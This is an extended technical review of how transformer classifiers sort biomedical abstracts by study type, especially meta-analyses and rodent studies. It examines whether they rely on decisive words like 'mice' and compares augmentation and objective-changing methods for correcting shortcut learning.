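The 2017 classifiers learned from about 430 abstracts at a time. Newer ones start from pretrained transformers and often train on thousands of labelled abstracts or more. When the task is only to identify meta-analyses or animal studies, they seldom miss one, but most published scores don't show whether the classifiers rely on the decisive word.

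### Meta-analyses and rodent studies in PubMed

The most direct evidence comes from *Clinical study type classification, validation, and PubMed filter comparison* (van IJzendoorn, Habets and colleagues, 2022), which describes a PubMedBERT model fine-tuned to sort abstracts into six study types and a leftover group. Two of the types, systematic reviews with a meta-analysis and primary research on rats or mice, match the articles that the 2017 classifiers got wrong.

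The training data were about 50,000 abstracts from the first week of January 2018. Two experienced raters both labelled 4,867 of them independently and divided the other 45,000 between them. Labelling an abstract took five to ten seconds, which suggests that a word or two often determined the label. Even so, the raters at first disagreed on whether 46 abstracts described rodent studies. Seven disagreements remained after a second round, and the final count of rodent studies was 403.

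To find the rare types, the raters used active learning. They gave a naive Bayes classifier five relevant and five irrelevant abstracts, and it ranked the rest by probable relevance. The raters labelled the top-ranked abstracts, the classifier updated its ranking, and they stopped once it had shown them 200 irrelevant ones. This saves a lot of reading but could miss the abstracts that matter here. A mouse study written in the style of population health research would rank low, so the raters might never have seen it, and it would then have entered the training data with the wrong label.

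The test abstracts came from January 2022. Each rater labelled 2,500, and the researchers then discarded most of the leftover group, reducing the test set to 2,000. The table sums both raters' results.

| Study type | In the test set | Found | Recall | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic review with meta-analysis | 101 | 100 | 99% | 13 | 88% |
| Systematic review without meta-analysis | 38 | 36 | 95% | 20 | 64% |
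| Rodent study | 176 | 165 | 94% | 44 | 79% |
| Randomised controlled trial | 61 | 51 | 84% | 13 | 80% |

The classifier found 100 of 101 meta-analyses, far better than the 2017 error on A1 would suggest. But the raters defined this class as "an explicit mention of a meta-analysis", so the word itself practically determined the label. A plain text search might have done as well, but the researchers did not include one for comparison. Their result does show that a fine-tuned transformer can learn something very close to a keyword rule when it has plenty of examples. If the doubly labelled abstracts are typical, the training set contained roughly 700 meta-analyses and 3,300 rodent studies. Unlike the coders of translational stages, the classifier did not have to decide what kind of research a meta-analysis pooled.

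The rodent class is closer to the coders' rule, because it excludes research on rodent cell lines and anything that isn't primary research. The classifier wrongly flagged nine abstracts as rodent studies according to one rater and 35 according to the other. This large gap suggests the raters used different criteria for rodent studies or one of them missed some, so the true precision may be higher than 79%.

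However, discarding most of the leftover group inflates the precision. If all the false alarms came from that group and were equally frequent among the discarded abstracts, precision on the full 5,000 would be about 73% for meta-analyses and 57% for rodent studies. The raters also apparently left most human studies in the leftover group, since only 39 of the 2,000 test abstracts were labelled as human studies other than randomised trials, compared with nearly half of the doubly labelled abstracts from 2018. This makes the data a poor test of whether the classifier confuses human and rodent studies.

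Van IJzendoorn and colleagues also checked PubMed's own filters and report that the filters found only seven of 40 meta-analyses and ten of 39 randomised trials. These figures are hard to trust. The researchers say the comparison covered the 4,867 abstracts from 2018, but elsewhere they count 83 meta-analyses and 218 trials in that set. One rater found 40 meta-analyses and 39 trials in the 2022 test set, so the researchers may have mixed up the two samples. The sample was also drawn from all of PubMed, whereas the library indexes only the MEDLINE part, and an article without indexing can easily lack the tag.

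### Species is easier than study design

Telling animal studies from other research in ordinary abstracts is no longer difficult. On 2,645 neuroscience abstracts, 379 of them animal studies, GPT models and fine-tuned BERT models both reached F1 scores of up to 0.99.

The scores fell when the same models had to choose among 14 study types. The best BERT model, SciBERT, reached an F1 of 0.84, GPT-4 reached 0.65 with its best prompt, and GPT-3.5 reached 0.54. SciBERT correctly identified 69% of the animal studies that tested a treatment other than a drug. It labelled most of the rest as other kinds of animal study, so it had recognised the species but misjudged what the researchers did to the animals. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are several generations old, so their scores don't indicate how well a language model from late 2026 would do.

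This collection, too, doesn't test the hardest combination, where "systematic review" and "mice" both describe the study. Its 14 types include systematic reviews of research on people, but the annotators found none of animal experiments and dropped that type.

*Enhancing automated indexing of publication types and study designs in biomedical literature* (Menke, Ming and colleagues, 2025) gives further evidence that species causes little trouble. Its classifier assigns 61 publication types, with separate labels for randomised trials in people and in veterinary medicine. It confused these two labels once among 33,247 test articles. Adding the heading "Animals" as an extra label during training made little difference, which the researchers take as a sign that the model already picks up the study population from the text.

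However, the classifier did not need the name of the animal for this, because it also received the name of the journal, and a trial in a veterinary journal is unlikely to have human patients. Veterinary trials mostly concern dogs, cats, horses and farm animals, whereas a mouse experiment on a human disease shares much more of its vocabulary with human medicine.

### Sixty publication types and one average

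An earlier classifier from the same group shows that an average can reveal little about one class. For *Publication Type Tagging using Transformer Models and Multi-Label Classification*, Menke, Kilicoglu and Smalheiser (2025) assembled 1.25 million articles covering 59 publication types, with labels taken from PubMed headings. They fine-tuned PubMedBERT on titles, abstracts and details such as the journal and the number of authors. An article could have several types or none.

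On 64,400 test articles, the best version had an AUC of 0.969 and an F1 of 0.632, both averaged with equal weight for every type. An older set of support vector machines had an AUC of 0.914 and an F1 of 0.416. Both systems look good by AUC, but the older one looks poor by F1.

AUC and F1 can differ this much when a type is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 articles belong to a type, and a classifier flags 70 of them along with 50 of the other 9,900. It has wrongly flagged only about 0.5% of those 9,900, so its AUC can be excellent. But its precision is 70/120, or 0.58, and its F1 is 0.64. Major and colleagues reported only AUC, so their classifiers may have made more errors than readers would expect from the high scores, although their classes were much less rare.

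Scores vary widely between individual types. In the later work by Menke, Ming and colleagues, the average F1 was 0.690. Systematic reviews scored 0.90 and genome-wide association studies 0.87, but cohort studies scored 0.56 and random allocation 0.55. Systematic reviews may have scored so well partly because the researchers distrusted PubMed's tags for systematic reviews from before 2019 and selected these articles with search terms instead. Certain words had therefore largely determined the label before classification, as with the meta-analyses of van IJzendoorn and colleagues.

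For randomised trials and several other clinical types, the researchers also removed editorials, letters, comments, guidelines and reviews from the positive examples, because these often discuss a type of study without being an example of it. They also added labels such as "Meta-Analysis as Topic", which let the classifier distinguish an article about meta-analyses from one that reports a meta-analysis.

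Classifiers still make some errors by mistaking the role a word plays in the text. One labelled the plan for a randomised trial as a completed trial. Menke, Ming and colleagues attribute this error to the training labels, because PubMed tagged such protocols as trials until around 2019. The classifier had correctly learned the old convention, but the test counted its label as an error.

### The decisive word can be missing from the abstract

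Menke, Ming and colleagues also trained classifiers on a smaller set of 24,398 articles with machine-readable full texts. Adding material from the full text raised the F1 score over all decisions from 0.616 to 0.631. The gains were larger for some study designs, such as randomised trials in people (from 0.629 to 0.671) and double-blind studies (from 0.645 to 0.691).

Sentences from the full text that contained the name of a publication type were among the most useful additions. The researchers found most of these sentences with simple text patterns. So some of a classifier's apparent failures to use a decisive word may occur because the abstract doesn't contain it, in which case the classifier can only guess from the rest of the abstract.

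BERT's 512-token input limit makes it difficult to fix this by supplying the whole article. The researchers had to choose sentences or shorten the text, and the combined input often still exceeded the limit, so the software cut off the end.

### The same classes in older articles

A classifier can also lose accuracy when authors change how they write. In *Fine-Tuning and Benchmarking Transformer Models for Multiclass Classification of Clinical Research Papers*, Zhou, Lokker and colleagues (2026) used 162,380 papers that clinical experts had sorted into original studies, reviews, guidelines and non-experimental papers such as commentaries and case studies. They fine-tuned seven biomedical and scientific versions of BERT with 1,890 combinations of settings, and also tested the best models on 48,044 papers from a collection started in 2000.

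The table shows the results for reviews. The ranges cover the three models that the researchers examined most closely.

| Test set | Share of reviews | AUC | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the training data | 24.6% | 0.996 | 0.96 |
| Older collection | 6.4% | 0.95 | 0.66–0.69 |

The AUC fell by less than 0.05, while the F1 score fell by more than a quarter. Reviews are much rarer in the older collection, which by itself lowers precision, but this explains only part of the drop in F1. If precision and recall were both 0.96 on the newer papers and the error rates stayed the same, the smaller share of reviews would lower F1 only to about 0.90.

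Zhou and colleagues suggest that the rest may reflect differences in classification criteria and changes in how authors report their work. For example, an older review that never calls itself "systematic" would be harder to recognise, though the study did not test whether particular phrases were missing. None of its four classes is specific to meta-analyses or animal research, so this April 2026 benchmark does not directly measure the 2017 problem.

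### Mouse experiments as evidence about cancer

Only one of these studies looks at the word "mice" itself. Hisch and Wang used CIViC, an open database in which experts link genetic variants in tumours to treatments and grade the evidence for each link. The grades run from A to E:

- A: an association established in human medicine
- B: clinical trials or other data from multiple patients
- C: case studies of one or a few patients
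- D: preclinical evidence, such as experiments on mice or cell lines
- E: indirect evidence

Level D resembles T0, and "mice" is a natural cue for level D, although that level also covers work on cells. The researchers collected 3,369 abstracts from the database, and an abstract could have several levels. They fine-tuned six transformers on 80% of the abstracts. Their baseline was a tf-idf logistic regression with features for pairs of words. The table shows F1 scores by level for four of the seven classifiers. A dash means the study reports no score for that level. Hisch and Wang use PubMedBERT's newer name, BiomedBERT.

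| Level | Abstracts | Logistic regression | BERT | PubMedBERT | Long biomedical RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150 | 50.0 | 51.6 | 58.3 | 58.2 |
| B | 1,363 | 83.4 | 83.9 | 84.2 | 84.7 |
| C | 1,135 | 77.3 | 80.0 | 81.9 | 81.6 |
| D | 948 | 86.5 | 88.0 | 87.2 | 88.3 |
| E | 44 | – | – | – | 5.9 |

Every classifier did best on level D, although levels B and C had more training examples. On level D, logistic regression came within two points of the best transformer, which fits the idea that classifiers can identify preclinical research largely from a few telltale words.

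### What "mice" did to the predictions

Hisch and Wang applied integrated gradients to four test abstracts from each level to see which words mattered, and listed the ten highest-scoring tokens. For level D, "mice" was among the ten in five of the six transformers and ranked first in two. "Cells" or "cell" was also among the ten in all six. These classifiers therefore seem to have responded to the word a coder would look for.

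The lists have clear weaknesses, though. In a sample of four abstracts, a word can easily rank high by accident. Several of the top tokens for level C, for example, are fragments of "Von Hippel-Lindau disease", which happened to occur in the sample. Bastings and colleagues also found integrated gradients unreliable on BERT in their experiments. Deleting "mice" from the abstracts and rerunning the classifiers would have been a more convincing test.

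The word "mice" also appeared on the list for level E, where it ranked first for BERT. Hisch and Wang suspect that it misleads classifiers into treating indirect evidence as preclinical evidence, and they call it a kind of adversarial example. The classifiers would then be giving the word too much weight, the opposite of their error on A2. This explanation is plausible, since an abstract can mention mice while its clinical claim is another step removed from the experiment.

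But the evidence for it is weak. "Mice" was on the level E list for only one of the six models, and there were only 36 level E abstracts to train on. A classifier with so few examples would probably do badly on level E however it handled "mice". The list also doesn't show whether BERT would have classified any of the four abstracts correctly without the word.

The experts had not always based the labels on the abstracts. One two-sentence abstract reports that the drug larotrectinib can work in patients with a particular form of leukaemia. Its C label comes from the case study, but its D label comes from an experiment the abstract doesn't mention, in which researchers injected a patient's leukaemia cells into mice. By contrast, all the models correctly gave level D to an abstract stating that a treatment for children's brain tumours prolonged survival in mice.

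Hisch and Wang do not count how many labels are based on experiments the abstract does not mention. Such labels lower the test score and also affect training. An abstract that has the label D but no preclinical vocabulary pushes the classifier to treat whatever words are there, such as the name of a disease or a drug, as preclinical evidence.

Those names predict the evidence level well. A logistic regression given the database's entries for the disease, variant and drug, but no abstract, reached an overall F1 of around 85%. The best transformer, which was given the abstracts, reached 82.5%. The researchers therefore left these entries out of their main experiments, but the abstracts name the same diseases and drugs. A classifier could still get many evidence levels right without relying on any word that describes how the research was done.

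### One abstract with "randomized"

In the same study, BERT may have missed the decisive word "randomized" because it splits the word into pieces, while PubMedBERT keeps it whole. An abstract on a trial of two lung cancer drugs had the labels A and B, but BERT predicted only B. PubMedBERT predicted both and, according to the highlighting, gave "randomized" a lot of weight. Hisch and Wang present this as an example of the benefits of biomedical pretraining and vocabulary.

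The example does not isolate the cause, because PubMedBERT also learned from different texts, which could have taught it more about trials even with BERT's vocabulary. The illustration may also come from one of the other models, since the highlighted abstract keeps its capital letters and the version of PubMedBERT that the researchers list converts everything to lower case. On level A as a whole, PubMedBERT scored 6.7 points higher than BERT, but this difference is based on only 17 test abstracts.

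Hisch and Wang also gave GPT-4 the definitions of the levels and tested it on 20 abstracts. Without examples, it scored 88.4 on level D, about the same as the fine-tuned models on the full test set. With ten examples per level, that score dropped to 36.1. The test was tiny and the model is from early 2024, but adding examples evidently did not guarantee better use of the cues for preclinical work.

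### How PubMed tags an article with "Mice"

Anyone who searches PubMed for animal research depends on a similar classifier, because software now assigns most of the headings. The National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer began in 2002 as a tool that suggested headings to human indexers. *12 years on* (Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman, 2017) lists "Animals", "Humans", "Mice" and "Rats" among the check tags that the tool handled. Check tags are the headings that indexers consider for every article.

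The Medical Text Indexer (MTI) already used some machine learning for the check tags. According to ACT-IAC's *Providing MeSH Check Tag of NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI)*, a support vector machine used the title and abstract to produce confidence scores for tags on species, sex and age, and these scores were passed to MTI. Askin and colleagues examined the errors of the automatic version that followed, MTIA. According to the National Library of Medicine, MTIA used a dictionary and rules that people had refined over many years.

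The neural indexer that replaced it in 2024, MTIX, learned from millions of MEDLINE records instead. The US health department's AI inventory, HHS's *Medical Text Indexer-NeXt Generation (MTIX) MEDLINE Indexing*, describes MTIX's method as multi-stage neural text ranking. Menke, Ming and colleagues write that the library's most recent model proposes and ranks headings using PubMedBERT and convolutional networks, which detect short patterns of words.

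The National Library of Medicine (2024) told users that indexing would still rely on the title and abstract, because licences restrict the use of full texts and the model can take in only a limited amount of text. Human indexers usually have the full text, so MTIX, which learns from the headings they chose, has the same problem as the CIViC classifiers. An article can have the heading "Mice" because of an experiment that its abstract does not mention.

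The change of method should affect which errors occur. A dictionary rule reliably detects "mice", but it can misclassify an abstract that only cites earlier work in mice, as MTIA's errors showed. A network trained on human decisions may learn to use the surrounding words to tell whether the study itself used mice. However, it isn't guaranteed to give weight to a word in the dictionary, so it could make errors like the one on A2, which a dictionary would have avoided.

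### Audits of the automatic headings

The library reports good scores for the new system's human and animal tags, but most independent checks have examined its predecessors. In *Automated indexing using NLM's Medical Text Indexer (MTI) compared to human indexing*, Chen, Bullard and Giustini (2023) found that the older indexer tended to omit the tag "Aged" and was inconsistent about how specific a heading should be. They warn that full automation could introduce or perpetuate such inconsistencies.

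Headings also did worse than trained classifiers on the neuroscience abstracts. Classifying every article with an animal heading as an animal study found nearly all the animal studies, but it also flagged more of the other articles than the transformers did. This is partly because an indexer may add an animal heading to an article that only discusses animals, while the people who labelled these abstracts were looking for animal studies.

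*Assessing the performance of the National Library of Medicine's Medical Text Indexer* (2026), presented at a conference in June, audits MTIX, partly out of concern that an algorithm may overlook relevant concepts, choose headings that are too broad, or assign wrong headings because of rhetorical or technical language. A remark about earlier mouse experiments in the opening of a trial report is a likely source of such wrong headings.

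Researchers also use the headings as training labels. Menke, Kilicoglu and Smalheiser note that many randomised trials lack the corresponding tag in MEDLINE. A classifier that recognises such a trial from the word "randomised" is scored as wrong, and if the tag is missing from trials in its training data, it gives the word less weight.

### How much a good score can rule out

A classifier's score on one class limits how often it can miss a decisive word for that class. The classifier of van IJzendoorn and colleagues missed 11 of 176 rodent studies. Even if all 11 abstracts plainly named the animal, errors like the one on A2 would affect only about 6% of rodent studies, or at most about 11% allowing for the small sample. An average AUC over dozens of publication types sets no useful limit, because a classifier can do badly on one type without changing the average much.

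But a classifier that relies on the words "mice" and "rats" and one that relies on other laboratory vocabulary could each miss 11 studies. The first would probably do well on mouse studies in an unfamiliar field, while the second could fail on most of them.

Reading the missed abstracts would help to tell the two apart, and van IJzendoorn and colleagues had only 11. If most of them contain "mice" or "rats", the classifier can't be following the coder's rule. If none do, the test set contains no example of the 2017 error, and the classifier would have to be tested on an edited abstract to find out whether it makes that error.

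## Changing the training so that the word counts

If tests show that a classifier neglects "mice", the most direct remedy is to change its training. In 2017, Major and colleagues suggested adding more animal studies and adding documents made of simple sentences. These two additions would have different effects.

### What each added example teaches

In the invented set of 100 abstracts from the section on training, "mice" occurred in ten T0 abstracts, and the general vocabulary matched the label in all 100. After 100 training steps, "mice" had a weight of 0.4 and the vocabulary a weight of 4.6. An ordinary mouse study contains both cues, so its score is 5.0 and its probability of T0 is 0.993. The remaining error is 0.007, so further training on such an abstract barely changes the weight of "mice".

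The document "We studied mice" contains no laboratory or clinical vocabulary, so only "mice" contributes to its score. The same classifier gives it a score of 0.4 and a probability of 0.60. The error is 0.40, about 60 times as large, and the correction to "mice" is proportionally larger.

The table shows the results of retraining from scratch with ten extra examples of one kind. The last column is for a new mouse study that reads like clinical research.

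| Ten added examples | Weight of "mice" | Weight of the vocabulary | Probability of T0 for the new study |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 4.6 | 0.02 |
| Typical mouse studies | 0.6 | 4.5 | 0.02 |
| "We studied mice" | 2.2 | 4.4 | 0.10 |
| Mouse studies that read like clinical research | 4.4 | 3.3 | 0.76 |

Adding more mouse studies of the usual kind has almost no effect. Adding the simple sentences raises the weight of "mice" more than fivefold, but the new study still ends up in the wrong class. No other word in these sentences counts against T0, so training can fit them without making "mice" outweigh the clinical vocabulary. Longer training doesn't help either. With k simple sentences, the new study's probability of being T0 settles at k/(k + 90), where 90 is the number of abstracts without "mice", so it would take more than 90 sentences to reverse the decision.

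When the set contains ten atypical mouse studies, "mice" outweighs the vocabulary after about 40 steps, compared with nearly 600 when it contained only one. But a clinical trial that cites earlier work in mice has the same two cues as the new study, so this classifier would also give it a probability of 0.76 for T0.

### Why short sentences may not help with long abstracts

A classifier that averages word vectors has a further problem with short documents. In "We studied mice", "mice" is one of three words, so its push of +15 adds 15/3, or 5, to the score. If the other two words contribute nothing, the probability is 0.99 and training has almost nothing left to correct. In an abstract of 265 words that mentions mice once, the same push adds only 15/265, or about 0.06. That changes the decision only if the probability of T0 was at least 0.486 without it.

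The 2017 classifiers leaned moderately to strongly towards the wrong class on A2. Training on a few simple sentences would probably not have moved it to T0, unless its abstract mentions mice many times. Training on examples as long as a real abstract would require the word to have a much stronger effect on the classification, but it would take longer.

### A small training set for "mice"

A training set also has to include examples where the word appears but should not determine the class. The sentences below are invented, and their classes follow the coders' checklist.

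| Sentence | Class | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| We gave the drug to 40 mice. | T0 | The word decides alone |
| We gave the drug to 40 patients. | T1/T2 | The same sentence without the word |
| In a randomised, placebo-controlled experiment, mice tolerated the drug well. | T0 | The word against the vocabulary of trials |
| After promising results in mice, we tested the drug in patients. | T1/T2 | Earlier work in mice |
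| After promising results in patients, we tested the drug in mice. | T0 | Earlier work in patients |
| We reviewed trials of the drug in patients and excluded studies in mice. | T3/T4 | An exclusion criterion |

The fourth and fifth sentences contain exactly the same words. A classifier that uses a bag of words or a plain average gives them identical scores, so it must get one of them wrong however many copies it trains on. Only a model that uses word order can learn both. A real training set would need many wordings, other animals and longer texts.

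### Four hundred swapped sentences

The experiment closest to the last three rows is in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, by Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020). They used BERT and MNLI, a dataset from which models learn that a second sentence follows from the first if it repeats the same words. They swapped the subject and object of MNLI sentences, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labelled the second sentence as not following from the first. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 such pairs to the training data and tested the models on HANS, a set of pairs that break the word-overlap pattern.

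With the largest set, accuracy on the pairs where word overlap is misleading rose from 0.28 to 0.73, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 0.84. For HANS pairs with a swapped subject and object, 101 examples gave an accuracy of only 0.53, but 405 were enough for a perfect score. Tripling that number had a moderate and inconsistent effect.

Accuracy also improved on constructions that the added pairs did not contain, rising from 0.33 to 0.83 on sentences with relative clauses. Accuracy on passive sentences improved little, reaching only 0.13, and adding passive examples produced an even lower accuracy of 0.01 on those sentences. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represented who did what to whom and needed a few examples to connect this to the task, but that it may lack a good representation of passives.

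However, this training made the models less accurate on pairs where word overlap gives the right answer. Similarly, a classifier trained on sentences about earlier mouse work could become less likely to recognize real mouse studies.

The added sentences were often odd ("A lot of noise made the carriage"), and some had the wrong label, but this did not lower accuracy on MNLI. So the sentences in a training set for "mice" can probably be awkward, but they must provide the right contrast. The models did not improve when Min and colleagues shuffled the words and assigned labels at random.

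### Learning the template instead of the rule

The main danger is that a model learns to recognise the added sentences and applies the rule only to them. If every short document in the training data is about mice and has the label T0, the rule "short documents are T0" fits the data just as well as "mice means T0".

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, show how easily this can happen. They took models that had finished their ordinary training and continued it on a small sample from a test set designed to be difficult. The results varied widely:

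- One set appended "and false is not true" to sentences, because negation words push models towards "contradiction". About 100 examples removed over 90% of one model's loss of accuracy, with no harm to its ordinary results.
- With misspelt words, the extra training hardly helped, but it did no damage.
- With questions about quantities, 100 examples removed the whole loss for one model and 750 did so for another, but both became substantially less accurate on ordinary pairs.

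Liu and colleagues found a simpler explanation for the third result than fast learning of arithmetic. About 35% of the examples contained "more than" or "less than" in the second sentence, and 95% of those had the label "neutral". Three rules of this kind gave over 80% accuracy. In a reading comprehension set, the misleading sentence always came last in the paragraph, so the models probably learned to ignore the last sentence. They also warn that a set with only one label teaches a model to predict that label. This would apply to a collection containing only "We studied mice" and its variants.

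Template length matters even for transformers. Min and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that added HANS examples to the training data. The improvement carried over to another word-overlap test, but only for sentences about as long as those in HANS. Training on simple sentences may therefore not help with abstracts, which are dozens of times longer.

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) tested this danger in *Diversify Your Datasets* by training BERT on sentence pairs built from one kind of template and testing it on pairs built from another. Crowdworkers filled in the gaps in the templates. In one task, BERT had to recognise that "I baked him a cake" means the same as "I baked a cake for him". It struggled to transfer this from simple templates, with fewer than 16 words, to complex ones, with more than 25, and needed a relatively large variety of complex sentences in training. In the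 other task, which involved comparing numbers, what BERT learned on one range of numbers failed on another. A test that drew its examples from the training templates could have missed both problems.

For "mice", the most important test is therefore on full abstracts.

### Training on a whole test suite

CheckList suites contain dozens of rules, so researchers can use them to test whether training on some rules helps with others. In *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) trained BERT on the published suites, each time leaving out one rule or a whole class of rules, such as negation. They compared four types of training: ordinary data only, ordinary data followed by the suite, a mixture of the two, and ordinary data followed by the mixture.

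The table shows results for the first three types on sentiment and reading comprehension. The last three columns give the harmonic mean of the share of tests passed and the ordinary score, so a model has to do well on both to score highly.

| Task and training | Ordinary score | Combined: rules in training | Combined: rule left out | Combined: class left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, ordinary data only | 91.7 | 72.9 | 72.9 | 72.9 |
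| Sentiment, then the suite | 82.3 | 90.3 | 86.6 | 81.0 |
| Sentiment, mixture | 91.3 | 94.2 | 91.0 | 80.1 |
| Reading, ordinary data only | 84.6 | 67.6 | 67.6 | 67.6 |
| Reading, then the suite | 3.8 | 7.3 | 7.0 | 6.9 |
| Reading, mixture | 85.5 | 91.4 | 66.5 | 64.4 |

In reading comprehension, a model trained only on the test suite in the final stage passed the tests but gave the exact answer to just 3.8% of ordinary questions. Mixing in ordinary data prevented this, but the benefit did not extend to rules the model had not seen, where the combined score was slightly lower than with ordinary training. In sentiment analysis, much of the benefit did extend to unseen rules. Across the tasks tested, training on ordinary data first and then on the mixture gave the most consistently good results.

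An earlier hate speech experiment, reported in *Checking HateCheck* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2022), had less favourable results. Training on some test cases helped mainly with rules of the same class, and accuracy fell on classes left out of the training and on ordinary data.

Training on sentences about mice might help a classifier with rats, which involve the same rule, but there is little reason to expect it to help with "meta-analysis". The evidence also favours mixing these sentences with ordinary abstracts over training on them alone as a final step. Luz de Araujo and Roth studied the effects of training on test suites, but they don't recommend it.

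### Changing one word in a real abstract

Editing existing abstracts avoids the problem of length. To create counterfactually augmented data, people edit a text just enough to change its correct label, then include both versions in the training set. For a classifier of translational stages, they could replace "mice" with "patients" or the other way round.

To strengthen "mice", it is better to edit trial abstracts than mouse studies. In the invented classifier with weights of 0.4 and 4.6, replacing "mice" with "patients" in a typical mouse study leaves the laboratory vocabulary in place, so the probability of T0 is still 0.99, although the right answer is now "not T0". Training then makes a large correction to the weights of that vocabulary and of "patients", but none to the weight of "mice". Replacing "patients" with "mice" in a trial abstract gives a probability of 0.02 when the right answer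 is T0, so training corrects the weight of "mice". Some of the edited abstracts will be absurd, such as those with mice giving informed consent, so a person would have to check them.

Critics doubt that such edits are worth the effort. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) compared edited sentence pairs with the same number of new, unedited ones. Both improved accuracy on data from other sources, but the edited pairs did no better than the unedited ones and sometimes made models less robust on difficult examples. The improvement was associated with a greater variety of word sequences, and minimal edits add little variety.

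*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) identifies two possible reasons for such disappointing results. Edits can prevent a model from learning reliable features that the editors left unchanged, and they can strengthen misleading correlations already in the data. For example, if an editor turns a mouse study into a patient study but leaves in a mention of cages, the word appears with both labels and the classifier may learn to ignore it. The classifier may then do worse on an animal study whose abstract never names the species.

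Training on a small number of edited examples can also make a model less accurate on unedited ones. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), a RoBERTa model judged statements about tables. Further training on 100 to 300 counterfactual examples improved its answers to such examples but lowered its accuracy on the original tests.

Edits could still help with a single known word, because the critics mostly measure general improvement across a task. The 2020 critique itself suggests that expert guidance might make edits more useful against specific faults.

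### Texts written or rewritten by language models

Language models can supply the variety that minimal edits lack. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) used one to write counterfactual versions of film reviews that departed more freely from the originals. Classifiers trained on these versions outperformed those trained on crowdworkers' edits in most tests on texts from other sources.

Recent evidence is less encouraging. In *CURE*, Kocak, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their method with RAZOR, which uses GPT-3.5 Turbo to rewrite training texts that contain misleading words. They tested three pretrained models on reviews in which topics such as food no longer predicted the sentiment. RAZOR lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.8 points on film reviews and raised it by 0.3 to 1.8 points on business reviews. The scores are consistent with test sets of about 600 film reviews and 400 business reviews, so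 most of these differences represent only a few reviews.

We can conclude little from the comparison about generating sentences for "mice", because RAZOR edits individual words, the test concerned whole topics, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old. A current model could easily write thousands of varied abstracts in which mice are the subjects, part of an earlier finding or an exclusion criterion. But the danger of a template would remain if the generated abstracts shared a style that real ones lack. Generating abstracts for every class with the same model and instructions would at least stop that style from predicting the label.

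### Changing the objective instead of the data

Another approach keeps the training texts and changes the quantity that the training algorithm minimises. Three recent methods do this in quite different ways.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) needs training data from at least two sources, called environments. It looks for a classifier that suits all of them without adjustment. The usual version minimises

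Σ [loss + λ · (slope of the loss when all scores are scaled up or down)²]

with one term per environment. The slope is zero if neither larger nor smaller scores would improve the result there. Suppose a cue is right 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. The best score for that cue alone is the logarithm of the odds, which is 2.2 in the first and 0.85 in the second. No single weight suits both, so a classifier that relies on the cue pays a penalty. A cue that is right 90% of the time in both pays none. The setting λ determines how much the penalty counts.

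Grunenwald and colleagues tested invariant risk minimization (IRM) on a fixed, averaged DistilBERT representation, training only the final linear layer. They created misleading cues whose reliability differed between two training environments and whose association with the label reversed in the test data. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine experiments, by 7 to 58 points, but lost 2 to 12 points when the cue remained valid. If the cue is equally reliable in both training environments, IRM cannot detect that it is misleading.

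Interpolated learning (InterpoLL) doesn't need separate environments. In Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, a small, weak model first tries to classify the training texts. The method treats the texts it gets right as typical and the others as atypical, on the assumption that a weak model relies on shortcuts. During training, the vector of each typical text is mixed with that of a random atypical text from the same class:

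mixed vector = (1 − r) · typical + r · atypical

The share r varies at random between 0 and 0.5. The label stays the same because both texts belong to the same class.

CURE removes a whole topic, or "concept", from a text's vector. Kocak and colleagues had GPT-4o assign a concept to every text. They trained a small network to change the vectors so that a second classifier could no longer predict a text's concept from them. A third network was trained to reconstruct the original vector, to discourage the first from discarding other information. A final step sets how much of the concept the main classifier can use.

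The table gives one accuracy result per method, in per cent. The tasks differ, so the rows do not show which method is best.

| Method and task | Misleading cue fails: ordinary training | Misleading cue fails: new method | Usual test: ordinary training | Usual test: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRM, genre of films, planted words | 14.7 | 72.8 | 81.2 | 79.0 |
| InterpoLL, MNLI | 62.4 | 75.6 | 84.9 | 84.6 |
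| CURE, film reviews, RoBERTa | 78.8 | 83.5 | 88.5 | 89.7 |

IRM's gain was large partly because the planted words in the test always pointed to the wrong genre. Results have been mixed with less artificial environments. Luz de Araujo and Roth treated each rule in a test suite as an environment. When trained on the suite alone, IRM preserved reading comprehension, with 83.1% exact answers instead of 3.8%. When trained on a mix of suite and ordinary data from the start, it did worse than simpler methods, probably because the ordinary data counted as only one environment among dozens.

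Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) point out in *Trajectory-Guided Steering* that these methods also require retraining, often with labels for the misleading feature or the environments. The paper offers a correction at prediction time instead.

### Suppressing the right word

All three methods were designed to weaken cues, but the classifier needs to give "mice" more weight. They would help only if they weakened the surrounding vocabulary and left the decisive word alone, and none of them guarantees that.

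How IRM changes the weight of "mice" depends on the environments. Suppose one consists of laboratory journals, where 98% of abstracts containing "mice" are T0, and the other of clinical journals, where only 60% are, because many just cite earlier mouse work. The log-odds are 3.9 and 0.4, so IRM would treat "mice" as unreliable and reduce its weight. If "mice" were equally reliable in both environments but the style of writing varied, IRM would increase its weight.

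Class proportions can cause the same problem. Grunenwald and colleagues kept them constant because a cue's precision depends on how common the class is. The two batches of abstracts that Surkis and colleagues coded in 2016 would make poor environments because T1/T2 made up 10% of the first batch and 28% of the second.

Whether InterpoLL gives "mice" more weight depends on what the weak model learns. If the weak model relies on laboratory vocabulary, it will misclassify mouse studies that read like clinical research. InterpoLL then mixes those studies into typical T0 abstracts, and the features both groups share, including "mice", gain importance. If the weak model relies on "mice" itself, the atypical T0 abstracts will be studies of cells or zebrafish, and mixing them in reduces the word's influence. A small collection may also contain no suitable atypical abstract.

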